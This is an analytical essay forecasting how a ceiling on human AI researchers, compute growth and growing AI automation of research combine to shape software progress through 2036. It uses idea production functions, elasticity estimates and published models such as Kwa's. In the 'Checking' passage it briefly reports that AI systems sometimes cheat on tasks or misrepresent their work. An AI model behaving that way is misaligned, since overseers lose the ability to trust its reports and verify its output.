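If a third of the growth in software efficiency, measured in doublings, comes from scale, r in the worked example falls from 2 to 1.33. If the workforce then stopped growing but compute kept growing, the five-year gain would be 36-fold instead of 14-fold. Losing workforce growth would therefore matter less than the original example suggests, and a slowdown in compute would matter more.

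The current pace of progress is uncertain too. Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but Chan and colleagues use a more recent figure of 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year. The estimates use different methods, so the difference doesn't prove that progress has accelerated. If the newer figure is right and β is 0.5, g would halve 13 months after the workforce stopped growing instead of 22, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

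### What the three ceilings imply

The table converts the three workforce ceilings estimated from money and talent into progress. In these scenarios the workforce grows by 40% a year at first, more slowly than in the worked example. If that growth has been enough to keep efficiency tripling each year, r must be 3.3, so with λ at 1, β is 0.31. The last column gives the number of years each ten-year gain would take at today's pace.

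| Ceiling on frontier researchers | Yearly efficiency growth in late 2036 | Gain over ten years | Equivalent years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 1.4-fold | 770-fold | 6.1 |
| 59,000 | 1.6-fold | 3,900-fold | 7.5 |
| 195,000 | 2.0-fold | 16,000-fold | 8.8 |
| None | 3.0-fold | 59,000-fold | 10 |

The totals differ enormously, but the differences are modest when measured in years of progress. **With the middle ceiling, the slower-growing workforce sets software progress back by about two and a half years by late 2036.** Most of that delay builds up in the second half of the decade. The calculation assumes that efficiency can increase by a factor of thousands before it reaches a physical limit, which nobody has shown.

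The loss would be larger if r were lower. With an r of 2 and the same starting pace, the middle ceiling gives only 5.4 years' worth of progress. Most of that shortfall would occur without the ceiling, because a workforce that grew by 40% a year throughout would still produce only 7.0 years' worth. If r stays at 3.3 and λ is 0.5, the middle ceiling gives 8.3 years' worth, so duplication among researchers would reduce the loss by about a third.

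## Allowing for computing power

A ceiling of 59,000 researchers was estimated to put AI progress about two and a half years behind by 2036. That estimate counts people as the only input to research, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If extra compute can make up for missing researchers, a plateau in headcount will delay progress less than estimated.

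### Two ways to combine people and compute

To include compute in the idea production function, we replace L, the number of researchers, with research effort, F:

dS/dt = k × F^λ × S^(1 − β)

F depends on both L and experiment compute, C. The simplest formula for it is the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard tool in economics:

F = C^a × L^(1 − a)

Here a is compute's share, between 0 and 1. If a is two-thirds, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more researchers raise it by about 0.33%. Neither input ever stops being useful, however scarce the other is. In the long run, software efficiency grows at

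g = r × (a × growth rate of C + (1 − a) × growth rate of L)

For OpenAI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts a at 0.67 and r at about 0.95. If the workforce stays flat while experiment compute doubles every year, research effort grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, and efficiency growth settles at a factor of 1.55 a year. That is well below today's tripling, but without compute in the equation, efficiency growth would fall towards zero.

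The second form, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows for inputs that replace each other more or less easily:

F = [a × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

C and L are now measured as multiples of their present levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either eventually holds research back. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

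The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes if the workforce stays flat, experiment compute doubles every year and a is two-thirds.

| Elasticity (σ) | After 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 18 | 535 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most triple, because the researchers end up with more compute than they can use. After one year, though, that row is close to the two above it, so it would be hard to tell the three apart from a short record.

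The same kind of limit applies when labour is plentiful and compute is scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

The most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Headcounts came from PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job sites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They then estimated

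ln(C ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by a larger factor than its relative price fell. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes, so a company short of researchers could run more experiments instead.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute. A useful test may have to grow with the best models, so they divided research compute by the compute used for training. Experiments became more expensive relative to people, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell, but the ratio of experiments to people barely responded. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that adding only experiments or only people is useless.

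The second estimate is especially fragile because there were no yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right.

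Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. Getting this ratio wrong by a constant factor would not bias σ, but an error that changed over the decade would. The headcounts are also doubtful, since market-research estimates for OpenAI later proved far too high.

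*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) described these findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among its co-authors.

Whether a forecaster counts raw compute or the number of frontier-size experiments it allows may matter more than the value of σ. If experiment compute and the compute needed for a frontier training run both double every year, the number of frontier-size experiments stays the same. People are then the only input that can grow, so if headcount plateaus, research effort stops growing whatever the value of σ.

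### A forecast with no researchers in it

Unlike the labour-only equation, the main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the only input to research on algorithms, so a hiring freeze has no effect in the model. The paper argues that this assumption is plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and that it keeps the mathematics simple. Since compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

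As a check, the paper compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and time horizons. The comparison can't show whether research needs people, because the algorithms don't change within a family.

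The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI reaches 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029, on tasks that take a person one month. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

The dates already look too late. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, models would progress from 12-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's level in early 2026, to one-month tasks (about 170 hours of work) by mid-2028. The slowdown would begin around then, so one-month tasks might be delayed only a little, while longer tasks could still be delayed by years.

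An appendix to the paper adds human researchers in Cobb-Douglas form, which gives the smaller reduction of 45% mentioned earlier. But the calculation uses 0.67 as the exponent for labour, citing Ho and Whitfill, who give it as the exponent for compute. Correcting the exponents and using Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute growth gives a reduction of about 47%, so human labour matters even less.

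Under the corrected formula, if OpenAI's headcount stopped growing while its compute kept growing about 3.7-fold a year, time horizons would eventually grow 6% to 11% more slowly. The 6% figure assumes that headcount had been growing 1.6-fold a year, as in the appendix, and the 11% figure assumes 2.3-fold, as in Ho and Whitfill.

### What researchers would do with 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies suddenly replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and there would be enough extra compute to run the copies.

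| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10 times, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 |

Most of them named the time and compute that experiments take as the main limit. One said a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments, so more labour would not help enormously. Others expected AI workers to get more out of each experiment by designing it better, catching subtle bugs or stopping it early. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs alone ranged from 5% to fivefold.

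The researchers also disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. Small experiments mostly require coding time, so abundant labour would make many more of them possible. But some techniques work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

If a 900-fold increase in labour speeds up progress between 2 and 20 times, the exponent on labour is between 0.10 and 0.44. The Cobb-Douglas formula with a compute share of two-thirds and a λ of 1 predicts a speed-up of nearly 10 times, which is between 2 and 20. The comparison is loose, because thinking faster is not the same as having more people. The speed-ups are also averages over several years, during which the easier ideas would run out.

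Under the middle ceiling, frontier companies would have about a fifth as many researchers by late 2036 as they would if growth had continued at 40%. With those exponents, research at the same level of software efficiency would be 16% to 52% slower. The interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research.

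### Whether compute or labour is the tighter limit

If computing power is what limits AI progress, a plateau in the number of researchers would matter little. Extra researchers would mostly have to wait for chips, and progress would depend on how fast companies could get more of them. Forecasters who hold this view have much more reason to track chip factories and power supply than the number of researchers.

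This is hard to believe at the extremes. Suppose OpenAI kept all its chips but had a tenth of its researchers, or researchers who all worked ten times more slowly. They would struggle to write enough code to use all the chips, and would take longer to notice when an experiment was pointless. Progress would clearly slow. It would be an odd coincidence if today's headcount were exactly the point at which adding researchers stopped helping.

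Researchers' pay supports this argument, since companies wouldn't offer millions of dollars if additional researchers contributed almost nothing. However, the highest pay may mostly reflect the scarcity of people who have already led large training runs, so a plateau in the total number of researchers might still slow progress only a little.

Past growth in compute also counts against the view that people and compute are strong complements. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute per employee grew about 1.6-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If people were a hard limit, much of that extra compute would have been wasted. A defender of the view can answer that experiments got bigger as models did, so each employee may not have had more experiments to work on.

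The balance could also shift if growth in compute slowed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on small amounts of compute, because the supply kept rising. If it stopped rising, they might find such algorithms, which would make researchers more valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the answers were 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling both would make progress 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times as fast. An answer of 2 would mean each input is worth more when the other grows too, and the three answers fit an elasticity of 0.5. Such a survey would be much cheaper than giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, though managers could be wrong about what they would do with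 either.

### Crediting people with progress that compute produced

When headcount and compute rise together, a forecaster who looks only at headcount credits researchers with the progress that came from compute as well. The table divides the credit between the two in three ways, using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, with staff growing 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold. All three divisions exactly match the past tripling of software efficiency, so a good fit to past data doesn't show that the credit is divided correctly.

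| Who gets the credit | Past growth | Long-run growth if hiring stops | Long-run growth if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 3-fold | None | 3-fold |
| Compute only | 3-fold | 3-fold | None |
| Two-thirds compute, one-third people | 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

One sign of the error is that the estimate of r drops sharply when the forecaster adds compute to the calculation. Another is that the estimate changes a lot when the forecaster leaves out a year or two, because data in which compute and staff grow together contain almost no information about their separate effects. The most useful data come from periods when the two grew at different rates, such as a year in which a company received many new chips but hired few people.

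Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its share of the contribution to research effort. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Compute's share was 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, or about 70% at both excluding final training runs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving its models, so compute's share was at least 59%.

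These shares support a value near two-thirds for a, but they aren't exact. Staff costs include salespeople's pay, so compute's share is too low. If companies can't hire as many good researchers as they would like at current pay, the shares understate what an extra researcher would add.

The next table applies this correction to the middle ceiling of 59,000 researchers, with the same starting assumptions as before and λ at 1. Experiment compute triples each year at first, and its share is two-thirds. That lowers r from 3.3 to 1.3. The figures show software progress between late 2026 and late 2036, measured in years of progress at today's pace.

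| Assumption | Headcount keeps growing 40% a year | Middle ceiling | Years lost to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are the only input | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute keeps tripling | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute grows 1.5-fold a year from late 2028 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| CES with σ of 0.5, compute keeps tripling | 6.3 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

In the last row, progress slows even without a ceiling, because compute grows faster than the number of people who could use it. **In forecasts that account for compute's contribution, the ceiling on researchers reduces progress by roughly half a year to a year.** The loss would be larger if experiments have to grow as fast as the models themselves. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the slowdown in compute reduces progress by about three and a half years, several times as much as the ceiling on researchers does.

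## Adding automated research labour

In the forecasts that accounted for compute, a limit on the number of researchers left AI progress between half a year and a year behind where it would otherwise have been by 2036. Those forecasts assumed that people do all the research. AI systems already do some of it, and if their share grows fast enough, research effort could keep growing after companies stop adding human researchers.

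### Effective labour

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. (He is not the Charles Jones who developed the idea production function.) In the model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much a shortage of one kind of work slows the rest.

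The simplest version assumes that tasks can't replace one another at all, so extra code never makes up for a missing decision. Suppose 100 researchers spread their time evenly over 100 tasks, and AI takes over 50 of them. The same people can now put twice as much time into each of the other 50. As long as AI keeps up with its half, the whole project moves twice as fast. In general,

effective labour = L ÷ (1 − f)

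where L is the number of human researchers and f is the automation fraction, with each task weighted by the time people used to spend on it. At an f of 0.5 each researcher counts for two, at 0.9 for ten, and at 0.99 for a hundred.

Making AI better at the tasks it already does helps much less. If AI does half the tasks at a tenth of the cost of human labour, Jones's model gives 1.8 times as much progress for the same budget. This rises to only 2 times if AI does them for free.

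The formula gives a conservative estimate, because tasks can partly replace one another. For example, a team with unlimited code might run many crude experiments instead of thinking hard about one. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and practically unlimited AI work, effective labour in Jones's model becomes L ÷ (1 − f)², so automating half the tasks would quadruple it.

### How fast automation would have to spread

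Suppose the research workforce has been doubling every year and its growth drops to 10% a year. For effective labour to keep doubling every year, 1 ÷ (1 − f) has to grow by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.82, each year.

If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI lets them do it four times as fast, that frees three-quarters of their coding time, or 37.5% of all their time. This gives a starting value of 0.375 for f.

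| Years after hiring slows | Human researchers | f needed | Effective labour per researcher | Total effective labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.375 | 1.6 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 12,100 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 13,300 | 0.90 | 9.6 | 128,000 |

The required yearly increases in f shrink from 28 percentage points to 15 and then 9, but they don't necessarily get easier, because the remaining tasks are probably the hardest for AI. The share of work left to people is a more useful measure, and it has to fall by 45% every year. If f rose by 15 points a year instead, effective labour after three years would be about 76,000 rather than 128,000.

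The frontier companies' slowdown may be milder than this. If their growth dropped from 40% a year to 10%, f would have to reach only 0.70 in three years. Under the middle ceiling of 59,000, they would have about 54,000 researchers in late 2036 instead of 289,000. **To make up the whole difference, AI would have to do about 88% of today's research tasks by then, starting from 37.5%.**

### How much research AI does now

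The published figure closest to f comes from Anthropic. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that share were f, effective labour per researcher would have risen from 1.01 to 1.35 in five months. That rate would double it in a year, slightly faster than the break-even case requires.

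However, the record covers only five months, and Anthropic decides what counts as high-level supervision. The share can also rise without saving researchers any time, for example if AI runs a thousand extra tests that no one would have paid a person to run.

A second Anthropic figure, AI's share of the company's approved code, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Using that share as f would overstate it, because coding is only part of researchers' work. If coding takes half of their time, writing 80% of the code gives an f of at most 0.4, and each researcher counts for at most 1.7, rather than the five implied by an f of 0.8. Chan and colleagues also quote OpenAI and Google, which both describe AI as part of almost all their technical work. Those statements show that use is widespread but not how much time it saves.

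Other evidence concerns uplift, the factor by which AI speeds a person up. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa, who starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

A large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Suppose AI raised coding activity by 180% but finished software by only 30%. Finished software would then rise with roughly the fourth root of coding activity. If research output followed the same relationship, eight times as much code would make each researcher 1.7 times as productive. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the amount of code could overstate the amount of research.

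Employees' estimates of coding uplift from AI are higher than trial results. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average estimate was 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's later data put uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks those figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they sometimes had to work without it.

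The table converts these figures into effective labour. The survey and trial rows assume that coding takes half of a researcher's time.

| Evidence | Figure | Effective labour per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| METR's later uplift data | Coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast | 1.02 to 1.09 |
| Work AI completes at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | 1.35 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Coding 4 times as fast | 1.6 |
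| Code merged at Anthropic | 8 times as much | More than 2, by Kwa's argument |

The starting value of 1.6 in the break-even case is therefore plausible but may be too high. A lower start would reduce the target for f only slightly, but f would have to rise much more to reach it. If f started at 0.08, the top of the range from METR's data, it would have to reach 0.85 after three years instead of 0.90.

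### What people still do

AI systems still can't complete some research tasks, so people have to do them. For example, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also warn that AI systems can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive in real work.

One reason is that even if AI does 80% of a task correctly, the task may still take much of the time it took before, because somebody has to find and fix the other 20%.

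Judging what to try takes little of a researcher's time, but it can still limit how much AI adds to their output. If it takes 10% of their time and AI does everything else, each researcher can do the work of at most ten. This limit may not last. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next step was worth taking.

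**Checking.** People also have to check what AI has done. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. If checking a task takes a share c of the time needed to do it, the formula becomes

effective labour = L ÷ (1 − f + c × f)

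If c is 0.1, an f of 0.9 makes each researcher count for 5.3 researchers instead of 10, and even an f of 1 raises that only to 10. In the break-even case, f would then have to reach 0.99 in the third year instead of 0.90, and even full automation would not be enough in the fourth. AI could also do the checking, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

The number of researchers matters until AI does all the research. When f is 0.9, each extra researcher adds as much effective labour as ten did before automation. A company that has automated most of its research could therefore have more reason to hire, if it has enough compute for the extra work.

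People could remain the limit on AI research for a surprisingly long time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a day. Models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If the models were as good as experts and did nothing else, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. If 20 million AI researchers worked with 10,000 people, and no task could substitute for another, people would be the scarcer input until AI could do 99.95% of the tasks. Companies would probably find ways around the last few tasks well before then.

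### When AI does all the research

Once AI can do every task, including the checking, the size of the research workforce depends on compute and software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard way to model this:

number of AI researchers = Q × S

Q is the compute that runs them and S is software efficiency. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting Q × S in place of L in the idea production function and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

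g = k × Q^λ × S^(λ − β)

Suppose Q stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ. It also uses up easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, or λ ÷ β, is above 1. If r is below 1, each improvement brings in too few extra researchers to make up for the harder problems, and progress fades. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

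In the table, efficiency is tripling every year at the moment AI takes over, and compute is fixed.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.4 months | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.0 months | 12.8 | 18.1 | 25.6 |

The equation no longer includes human headcount. Ten thousand human researchers would add 0.05% to a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, so growth in their number would make almost no difference.

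Most technologies speed up their own improvement far too little to accelerate progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers develop the next photocopier a little faster, but the effect died out almost at once.

For AI, most central estimates of r are above 1, but their ranges extend below it. If r is above 1, how fast progress accelerates depends on λ minus β, not on r alone. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and find that the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Halving both leaves r the same but doubles that time to about three years.

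If r is below 1, progress fades only if compute is fixed. If compute grows, the growth rate of software efficiency, g, settles at r ÷ (1 − r) times the growth rate of compute, Q. At an r of 0.5, software efficiency would grow as fast as compute, again with no term for human researchers in the equation.

The need for experiments makes acceleration harder. If experiment compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, extra AI researchers affect only the remaining third, so acceleration requires r to exceed 3 instead of 1. The earlier estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI would be far below that threshold. The threshold is lower if better software also reduces the compute experiments need. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers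 can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs.

Ord adds a limit that the equation leaves out, the time each round of the loop takes. An automated researcher that finds a better training method doesn't become more capable until someone trains a new model with it, and large training runs can take three months or more. In the top row of the table, efficiency would pass every finite level within 22 months. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Efficiency could still grow faster than exponentially, through bigger gains in each round. Companies can also shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

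### Comparing AI and human research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI labour will far exceed human labour soon after the two become equal. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster.

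The comparison is uneven because the AI figure includes gains from better software and more chips, whereas the human figure is only a headcount. Human researchers also get better software and more chips every year, and a fair comparison would include the extra work this lets them do. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution, but they base its growth rate on the number of model copies companies can run, not on measured contributions to research.

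The ratio of 600 also exaggerates the gap, because it compares yearly percentages. Measured in doublings per year, 25-fold growth is about 80 times as fast as 4% growth. The 4% rate is also for researchers in general. The worked examples assume that the number of frontier AI researchers grows by 40% a year, and AI effort grows about ten times as fast as that by the same measure.

Ten times is still a lot, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on the larger figure. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold per year once it matches human effort. No human workforce could grow that fast for a decade. Until AI effort matches human effort, though, the growth rate of AI labour is a poor guide to research progress. If f stays at 0.375 and AI already keeps up with its share of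 the tasks, 25 times as many AI workers add nothing to L ÷ (1 − f).

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

If AI labour were already speeding up research substantially, progress should be accelerating. Progress on one measure, pretraining loss, suddenly accelerated. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code, as a step towards shared safety limits.

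*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause. AI-assisted research is one candidate, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of human research at once, along with compute it had not yet used for pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits a long stall. Averaged over the whole period from 2022, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, a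 little over twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

Some of the break could also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens and that the code sample was small, but doubts that these explain the curve's shape. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

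A similar dispute concerns Anthropic's models, whose capabilities began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, objects that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by about as much in 2024, when agents were still too weak to help. Both companies might instead have gained from training models to reason, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated when reasoning models arrived, except on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

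### Counting AI labour twice

Whatever caused these accelerations, recent trends already include any help AI gave, so a forecaster who extrapolates a recent trend and then multiplies it by today's uplift from AI counts that help twice.

Suppose software efficiency tripled last year, AI let each researcher do the work of 1.6, and λ is 1. Without AI, efficiency would have only doubled. The measured growth rate already includes AI's contribution, so multiplying it by 1.6 again would give 5.8-fold growth instead of the actual threefold. The error grows with uplift. If each researcher later does the work of 3.2, twice as much as now, the growth rate at a given level of efficiency should double, giving 9-fold growth a year. Multiplying the measured rate by the full 3.2 would instead give 34-fold growth.

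The simplest way to check whether a model counts AI labour twice is to run it on the past year. If it gives much faster progress than was measured, it probably does. A forecaster can avoid the error by applying only the increase in uplift since the period that produced the trend. Alternatively, they can take the trend from a time when AI did almost no research and apply the full uplift, though reasoning models may have changed the trend since then.

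The same mistake can affect estimates of r. If efficiency tripled each year while headcount grew by 40%, r comes out at 3.3. But if AI also raised effective labour per researcher by 30% a year, total research effort grew by 82% a year, and r is 1.8. Combining the 3.3 estimate with a forecast of automation would attribute AI's past work to people, then add AI's future work separately.

Compute can also be counted twice. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so a forecast shouldn't count all of a company's research compute towards both. How a company splits its compute between the two matters a great deal for the feedback loop, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the split.

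## Putting human and automated labour into a forecast

Several published models combine human researchers, automated labour and compute in a single forecast. In most of them, the growth rate of the human workforce is an assumption set in advance, so a reader has to find it and check how much the forecast depends on it.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa published the simplest of these models in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his version and describes its parameter values as educated guesses.

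The first equation is the Cobb-Douglas form of the idea production function, with effective labour in place of headcount:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the automation fraction. The exponent α applies to labour alone, and ζ applies to compute. Their sum corresponds to λ in the earlier formula that combined people and compute.

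The second equation links automation to capability:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

The left side is the ratio of the tasks AI can do to the tasks left for people. C × S is the effective compute of the best model, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation increases as models improve. The equations form a loop in which better software raises f, a higher f increases the effective labour each researcher supplies, and the extra labour improves the software faster.

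| Input | Value or range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.85 |
| Labour share, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.235 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year | |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly | |

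Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research and development by mid- to late 2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

Some assumptions are deliberately conservative. AI never automates 100% of the tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. The Cobb-Douglas form, however, makes the forecast dates earlier.

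In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, which varies one parameter at a time, 1/v and β matter most. In the equations, 1/v determines how much more effective compute is needed to raise f. Raising f from 0.375 to 0.99 multiplies the ratio of automated to human tasks by 165. That takes about 2 million times as much effective compute at the midpoint of 1/v, about 2,000 times as much at the low end of its range, and about 2 billion times as much at the high end. According to METR, the date moves past 2036 only if both 1/v and β are high.

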